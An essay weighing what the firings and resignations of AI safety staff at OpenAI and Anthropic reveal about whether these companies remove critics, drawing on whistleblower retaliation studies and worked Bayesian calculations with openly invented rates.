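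Investigators are also short of time. According to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, OSHA had 76 investigators at the end of 2018, down from 100 in 2014. They averaged about 40 new cases each that year. They were supposed to finish an investigation in 90 days but took 272 on average. Overworked investigators will probably fail to prove some true complaints. Staffing may change again. JD Supra describes a proposal for fiscal 2027 under which OSHA would keep 76 staff, about two thirds of its present whistleblower team, to handle claims under the workplace-safety law.

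OSHA upholds roughly 1 percent of all complaints, but that rate is little evidence of how many are true. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 complaints are true. If 200 of those settle, employees withdraw another 100 or take them to court, and investigators can prove only 10 of the remaining 200, OSHA will uphold 1 percent of the total. The rate could be the same if only 100 of the complaints were true.

The figures also don't show how often employees who report wrongdoing are punished for it, because they cover only people who believe they were punished and who knew where to complain. About three quarters of the 2023 determinations came under the workplace-safety law, and most cases under that law are very different from a dispute over model weights.

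### How the cost of losing a job changes reporting

*The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) tested whether employees report more wrongdoing when they can better afford to lose their jobs. It examined large increases in American unemployment benefits, which reduce the income an employee loses if she is fired for complaining. After the increases, employees filed more workplace-safety complaints with the regulator.

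Violations and penalties rose along with complaints, which suggests that the extra complaints were not mostly unfounded, though an inspector who arrives on a false tip may still find something wrong. The effect was concentrated in companies with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos expected retaliation to be more likely. Employees at those companies have the most to report and the most reason to stay silent, so a company may receive few complaints because its staff are afraid to make them.

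The study gives better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys because it measures what employees did when the financial cost of losing a job changed, rather than what they say they fear. But it doesn't give a rate of retaliation, and it concerns workers for whom unemployment benefits matter. Those benefits would do little to reassure an AI researcher with a million dollars of unvested equity. Letting her keep the equity might reassure her more, but nobody has tested this.

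Rewards can also offset the risk. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where such claims are common, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The three settled reward cases in their sample paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when appeals-court decisions raised the expected rewards, people filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger share of them, so the money did not attract only weak cases. Few warnings about an unsafe model would qualify, however, because the law pays for exposing fraud against the government.

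Legal protection may do less to encourage reporting when it comes without a reward. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections led employees to expose more frauds. The share of cases exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 percent after the law passed, though with only 38 cases in the later period, the drop could be due to chance. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, add that employees are often unsure whether a regulator will investigate their tip, and those who expect nothing to happen have little reason to take even a small risk.

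### Surveys of AI company staff

The evidence on AI companies is much weaker. In October 2026 the Movchan Agency published a survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said they had done so more than once. Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 42 percent gave fear of an industry blacklist as a reason and 40 percent feared losing equity or vesting.

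The figure matches the 82 percent in the fraud study only by coincidence, since this one is about people who kept quiet and the fraud study's is about people who were punished. The headline also makes the survey sound more specific than it was, because the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. An engineer who kept quiet about an overoptimistic sales demonstration would count. The percentage is weak evidence unless we know how many people the agency asked and how it found them, because people who have kept quiet at work may be keener to answer such a survey.

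According to *Call on AI Companies*, many current and former employees of frontier AI companies don't know, understand or trust their internal reporting systems. One interviewee said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about them. Another expected reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If that is right, a count of firings misses most of the retaliation, but a few interviews aren't enough to tell.

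AIWI has designed an anonymous survey that could become a better source. It is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns. Employees don't have to name their company, and AIWI says it won't rank companies, so its planned report may not help readers compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anonymity also makes it hard to confirm that respondents work where they say they do. AIWI plans to check by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer.

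Companies can also make such research difficult. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after it ran a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. The company may have had a legal objection to how AIWI contacted its staff, but the letter seems unlikely to persuade them that they can speak freely.

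### Base rates for an AI case

A reasonable starting estimate is that 22 to 46 percent of employees who report wrongdoing in the ordinary way will later say they suffered some form of retaliation. The share who lose their jobs over it must be much lower. If a fifth of those who suffered retaliation lost their jobs, which is only a guess, that share would be about 4 to 9 percent. A named employee who exposes a serious fraud probably has a more than 60 percent chance of losing her job or her main duties, and the chance may be around 80 percent.

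The risk of being fired is near the bottom of this range for an AI researcher who tells her manager once that a test was too short, and much higher for one who keeps pressing the board about a serious failure or takes it to outsiders under her own name. AI researchers' skills may help them find another job more easily than an accountant could in 2002, but that reduces the harm of being fired more than the chance of it. OSHA's 1 percent shouldn't be used to estimate either researcher's risk, because it describes what happens to complaints after the alleged retaliation.

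All these figures show what happened to people who spoke up. Judging whether a company fired a critic because of the criticism also requires knowing how often it fires people who have never criticised it.

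## What a dismissal shows about a company compared with a resignation

News stories about AI safety staff often count firings and resignations together. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, Hetzner (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that they followed Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company had reportedly fired, and Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had quit. The list gives a fair idea of how many people OpenAI was losing, but firings and resignations are different kinds of evidence. A resignation shows something about what the employee believes, because she chose to leave, while a firing is the company's decision and may show what its managers will tolerate.

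A departure can be evidence that the employee's safety concern was right, or that the company's managers look for ways to get rid of staff who complain about safety. A firing is mainly evidence about how managers treat critics. Google's firing of Blake Lemoine gave no reason to believe his claim that LaMDA was sentient, and would have given none even if Google had fired him out of pure irritation. A resignation can be stronger evidence about the concern, but only if the person who resigned was well informed and had good judgment.

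### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that 20 percent of AI companies remove critics. In a given year, these companies fire 8 percent of their critics, while the others fire 2 percent of theirs for ordinary reasons. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Among 1,000 companies with one critic each, the 200 that remove critics would fire 16 critics, and the other 800 would also fire 16. If an outsider knows only that a company has fired a critic, the chance that it is one that removes critics is 16 in 32, or 50 percent.

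The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. It is the probability of an event if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Here it is 8 divided by 2, or 4. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4 makes them even.

Critics also resign from companies that tolerate criticism, because they get better offers or lose an argument. So critics' resignation rates probably differ less between tolerant and intolerant companies than their firing rates do.

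| What the outsider learns | Rate at companies that remove critics | Rate at other companies | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company fired a critic | 8% | 2% | 4 | 50% |
| A critic resigned | 20% | 10% | 2 | 33% |
| The company fired a critic who admits an act that could cost anyone their job | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |

The last row is closest to several of the real cases. Aschenbrenner admits sharing a document, and Jasmine Wang admits opening an executive's email. Once an outsider knows that the employee did something many companies would fire anyone for, that act explains much of the firing, so the firing is weaker evidence of hostility. The ratio of 1.5 replaces the 4 rather than multiplying it, provided that critics at both kinds of company are equally likely to do such a thing.

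The estimate depends heavily on how serious the act was. If only 10 percent of employees at ordinary companies would be fired for it, the ratio would be 6 and the estimate would rise to 60 percent. If the employee had sold model weights to a competitor, nearly every company would fire her, so the firing would leave the estimate at about 20 percent.

If there is a 50 percent chance that the company removes critics, the chance that it fired this one for her criticism is lower, because companies that remove critics also fire people for ordinary reasons. If they would have fired 2 percent of their critics anyway, 4 of their 16 firings had nothing to do with criticism. That leaves 12 of the 32 total firings, or about 38 percent, that were for criticism.

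The starting estimate matters too. After the same unexplained firing, someone who began at 5 percent should move to about 17 percent, and someone who began at 60 percent should move to about 86, so they would still disagree. Platformer expected the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter to work as a "Rorschach test", in which readers would see whatever they already thought of the AI safety movement. Comments on a LessWrong forum post, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, followed much the same pattern. One commenter had already decided that OpenAI's safety efforts were for show, so the resignations added little. Another had only suspected it and called the resignations "a significant negative update". Both reactions make sense, because an estimate already close to certainty has little room to rise.

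### Kokotajlo's equity

The best-known costly resignation is Kokotajlo's. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, expecting to lose his vested equity as a result. Replying to a LessWrong post by simeon_c, he wrote that the equity was hard to value but had probably been worth at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. Someone only pretending to worry about AI would be very unlikely to give that up, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere.

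Kokotajlo's sacrifice shows how much he valued being free to criticise OpenAI, but it is only indirect evidence of how dangerous he thought the company was. He could have resigned, signed the papers and kept the equity, so he gave up the money for that freedom and not in order to leave. He wrote at the time that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He also remained under the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could not publish much of the evidence for his view.

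Within weeks of the publicity, OpenAI said it had not cancelled anyone's vested units, so he apparently kept the equity. His refusal to sign is still just as strong evidence of his sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. If another employee refuses similar terms, that may be weaker evidence, because they could reasonably hope to keep their equity too.

Kokotajlo's case also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety", according to a New York Times passage that Zvi quoted. Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He kept his job after making this serious complaint and chose to leave the next spring, so even if OpenAI was removing some critics then, it was not removing all of them.

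### Leike's reasons

Leike posted only the words "I resigned" on Tuesday 14 May 2024, then explained why that Friday. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time and thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

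The complaint about computing power is the most useful part because it can be checked. OpenAI had publicly promised the superalignment team 20 percent of its computing resources, and the company must have records of what the team asked for and received. A source told TechCrunch that OpenAI often turned down the team's requests. Kokotajlo's loss of confidence may have been just as well founded, but no such record could confirm it.

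Leike was not a neutral judge, since most managers think their team deserves more. What his reasons show about OpenAI also depends on how dangerous advanced AI is. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought fears of extinction were overblown. Someone who agreed with them could accept every fact in Leike's posts and still conclude that OpenAI was sensibly spending its money on products people wanted.

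Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and left the same day, instead called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI. He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. His statement counts slightly in OpenAI's favour if taken at face value, but he had tried to remove Altman six months earlier, which gave him another reason to leave and perhaps a reason to be polite about it. His praise is weaker evidence than Leike's criticism because departing executives usually praise the company.

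### Whether leaving is an alarm in itself

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that these departures were evidence about the company regardless of what the people leaving said. He thought OpenAI was probably the best place in the world for a top researcher worried about AI risk to work, because it had the most advanced models to study and an insider could sound the alarm if a dangerous one appeared. He inferred that people who gave that up must have concluded that the company had abandoned its commitment to safety. Salib considered whether OpenAI no longer needed the team and its leaders were only trying to stay relevant, but he rejected this explanation because he thought Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

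That answers the suspicion that they were protecting their careers, but Salib concludes too quickly that either OpenAI had turned away from safety or all these people were deluded. A researcher can leave because he has lost influence, is exhausted or thinks he can do more good elsewhere. Cullen O'Keefe, whom Salib counts among the alarming departures, went to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI, which sounds like a reasonable next job for someone who works on AI governance.

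If a worried researcher's departure is a bad sign, then a worried researcher staying should be a somewhat good one. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He also said he had friends still doing that work there, some on similar projects in other teams. They may have been more hopeful than he was, or less willing to give up their pay.

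Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he believed it was trying its best, and he stayed. Two well-informed people held similar views of the risk and made opposite choices, so Coxon's resignation told outsiders little about the danger that they couldn't learn from Hubinger's post.

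Axios reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, one of the companies he was attacking, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. His resignation is good evidence of what he believed but, by his own account, not of misconduct at Anthropic.

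What employees give up by leaving early differs between companies and changes over time. OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it would end its six-month wait for equity to vest, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Someone who quits OpenAI after four months may therefore give up less than Coxon did at Anthropic, which would make the resignation weaker evidence of sincerity.

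Outsiders learn most from a resignation over a single decision that they can examine themselves. Caitlin Kalinowski, a robotics leader at OpenAI, quit in March 2026 after the company agreed to put its models on a classified Defense Department network. In a statement printed by Fortune (2026), she wrote that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Outsiders can assess the agreement without trusting her judgement, though they can't see how much OpenAI deliberated. She also praised Altman and her team, which makes a personal grudge less likely.

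### What each side gains from its account

A fired employee has an incentive to describe a rule breach as an act of principle, since that makes her look better to her next employer and may help her get a settlement. The company has an incentive to describe criticism as a rule breach, since it can usually fire someone lawfully for the breach but not always for the criticism. Nearly everyone in these positions would say such things whether or not they were true, so a denial from either side is weak evidence.

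Statements that hurt the speaker's own case deserve more weight, because people seldom invent facts that help the other side. Coxon's remark that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety is believable partly because it made his resignation less dramatic. Aschenbrenner admitted that he had not always been diplomatic, and Google's Jeff Dean admitted that the company should have handled Timnit Gebru's departure with more sensitivity, though neither admission settles anything.

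Employees who resign face the opposite pressure, because a company may pay them to say nothing. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI's exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Vox also reported, as quoted by Pixel Envy, that most former employees gave in. William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked why, but his silence did not mean he was content. By September he had signed the "Right to Warn" letter and testified to the Senate.

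OpenAI has since dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork, so silence after a more recent resignation is slightly better evidence that the person has no serious complaint. The evidence is still weak, because former employees remain bound by confidentiality and many people dislike publicity.

Some resignations are also, in effect, firings. An employee who learns that she is under investigation may quit to keep a dismissal off her record, and a company that wants her gone will often be happy to let her. Resignations like these are one reason the invented resignation rate was higher at companies that remove critics. Gebru's exit shows how hard it can be to tell a resignation from a firing. Kokotajlo described OpenAI's safety staff as "increasingly marginalized" and "individually giving up". Managers may have been deliberately sidelining them, but people also give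 up when they lose an honest argument about what the company should do, and Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

### The critics who kept their jobs

The news reports disputed firings but not the critics who complain all year and keep their jobs. If a company had ten critics and fired one, then under the same invented rates as before, the chance that it removes critics would rise from 20 to about 36 percent, rather than to 50, because the other nine stayed. With fifty critics, a company that removes them would fire four in an average year and an ordinary company would fire one, so a single firing would lower that chance from 20 to about 4 percent.

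Some critics annoy a company more than others, which the sum leaves out. A company may put up with forty people who grumble over lunch and go after the one who takes her complaint to the board, so the result depends heavily on whom we count. When Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang lost their jobs in 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the open letter on pacing that summer. Three firings look like tolerance compared with the number of signatories, but three is a lot compared with the number of employees who dealt closely with outside safety groups. There may have been only a dozen of those employees, though only OpenAI knows the actual number.

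Some firings for criticism are also missing from the news, because the employee may take a payment, agree to stay silent and never appear in any list. We can't assume that these missing firings balance the missing critics who kept their jobs.

A firing can also make later silence harder to interpret. The Associated Press reported that the three researchers feared their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If that happened, a year without complaints or further firings would be poor evidence that OpenAI had become more tolerant, because fewer employees would be criticizing it openly.

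### Timing and mixed motives

A firing soon after a complaint is weaker evidence of retaliation when the employee complains often. If a researcher raises concerns roughly every two months, almost any firing date will fall within two months of her last complaint. Timing is better evidence when she has complained only once, or when managers had known for months that she had broken a rule but acted only after she criticised them.

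Outsiders also need to know when the investigation began. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all posted about pacing or other safety concerns in September 2026, and OpenAI's security staff reportedly asked for their phones the same month. The posts could have led to the phone checks by drawing attention to the researchers, but only if they came first. The public accounts don't give the dates.

The timing of a resignation is even harder to interpret, because the employee may have arranged it months ahead. Commenters on the LessWrong post noticed that Sutskever announced his departure the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and almost exactly six months after the vote to remove Altman. As possible explanations, they suggested a notice period, a wish to see the product finished, and an attempt by OpenAI to bury the news. The date is consistent with all three, so it is little help in choosing among them.

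A manager who would never invent a charge may still punish a critic's real breach more harshly than a friend's. Such mixed motives fit badly into a calculation with only two kinds of company, but the 60 and 40 percent in the table can represent them. At the first kind of company, 60 of every 100 critics who commit the breach lose their jobs, and 40 of those would have lost them at an ordinary company too. So even if it were certain that a company removes critics, there would be only a one in three chance that hostility made the difference for a particular employee fired after admitting that breach.

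### Several firings at once

The firings of Korbak, Balesni and Wang were almost certainly not independent. OpenAI reportedly found its grounds during one search for the source of a leak, and the same managers may have made all three decisions. If one search can lead to three firings at either kind of company, the three together are not much stronger evidence than one. By contrast, three independent firings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would have a combined ratio of 64 and would raise the estimate from 20 to 94 percent.

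The same problem affects resignations on a larger scale. Multiplying a ratio of 2 for each of fourteen departures would give a combined ratio of more than 16,000, which is absurd. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures from OpenAI's safety teams were not coordinated, but the people who left had watched the same boardroom fight and seen the same friends go. Lists of departures can also make them look closer together in time than they were. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote in mid-May 2024, in a post that Hetzner reprinted, that Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders had left "over the last week or so", but Saunders had resigned three months earlier.

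Wang pointed to earlier cases, writing that the three researchers "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", according to Forlini. Those cases are relevant, and someone who thought Aschenbrenner's firing was retaliation should start out thinking retaliation more likely in the 2026 firings. But it is easy to count the same suspicion twice. A person may distrust OpenAI's account of the 2026 firings because of what happened to Aschenbrenner, then become surer that Aschenbrenner was telling the truth because of the 2026 firings, all without new evidence about either case.

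### How little a disputed firing may show

There is a good case that a disputed firing reveals almost nothing about a company. Even a decent company will sometimes fire a safety researcher for a real breach of confidentiality and say little about it on legal advice, while she denies the accusation. The headlines would be the same for a company that fires its critics.

An ordinary company also knows that firing a well-known safety researcher will bring bad publicity, so it has reason to fire her only over something serious. Managers who just want her to leave have quieter options, such as giving her dull assignments or offering her a generous payment to go. On this view, the public firing of a prominent critic might even suggest that she had done something fairly bad.

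The sceptic can add that the result depends on the inputs. If ordinary companies fire 6 percent of their critics instead of 2 percent, because critics break more rules, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.3 and the estimate rises only from 20 to 25 percent. Nobody has the data to say which firing rate is closer to the truth.

Most of this is true of a firing when outsiders know only that the two sides disagree. The point about publicity is weaker, because angry managers don't always consider the press coverage. Google ended Gebru's employment within a day of her email and spent months dealing with the consequences.

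Small pieces of evidence can also add up. Five firings with a ratio of 1.5 each, years apart and decided by different managers, would raise the estimate from 20 to about 65 percent, though critics who kept their jobs in those years would lower it. Outsiders sometimes learn more than the fact that the reason for a firing is disputed. Checking a leak allegation, especially by comparing the fired employee with colleagues who did the same thing, can raise or lower the ratio a lot. If a company found ten similar breaches, fired the three employees who had criticised it and sent the other seven a reminder, even a sceptic should think the company probably removes critics.
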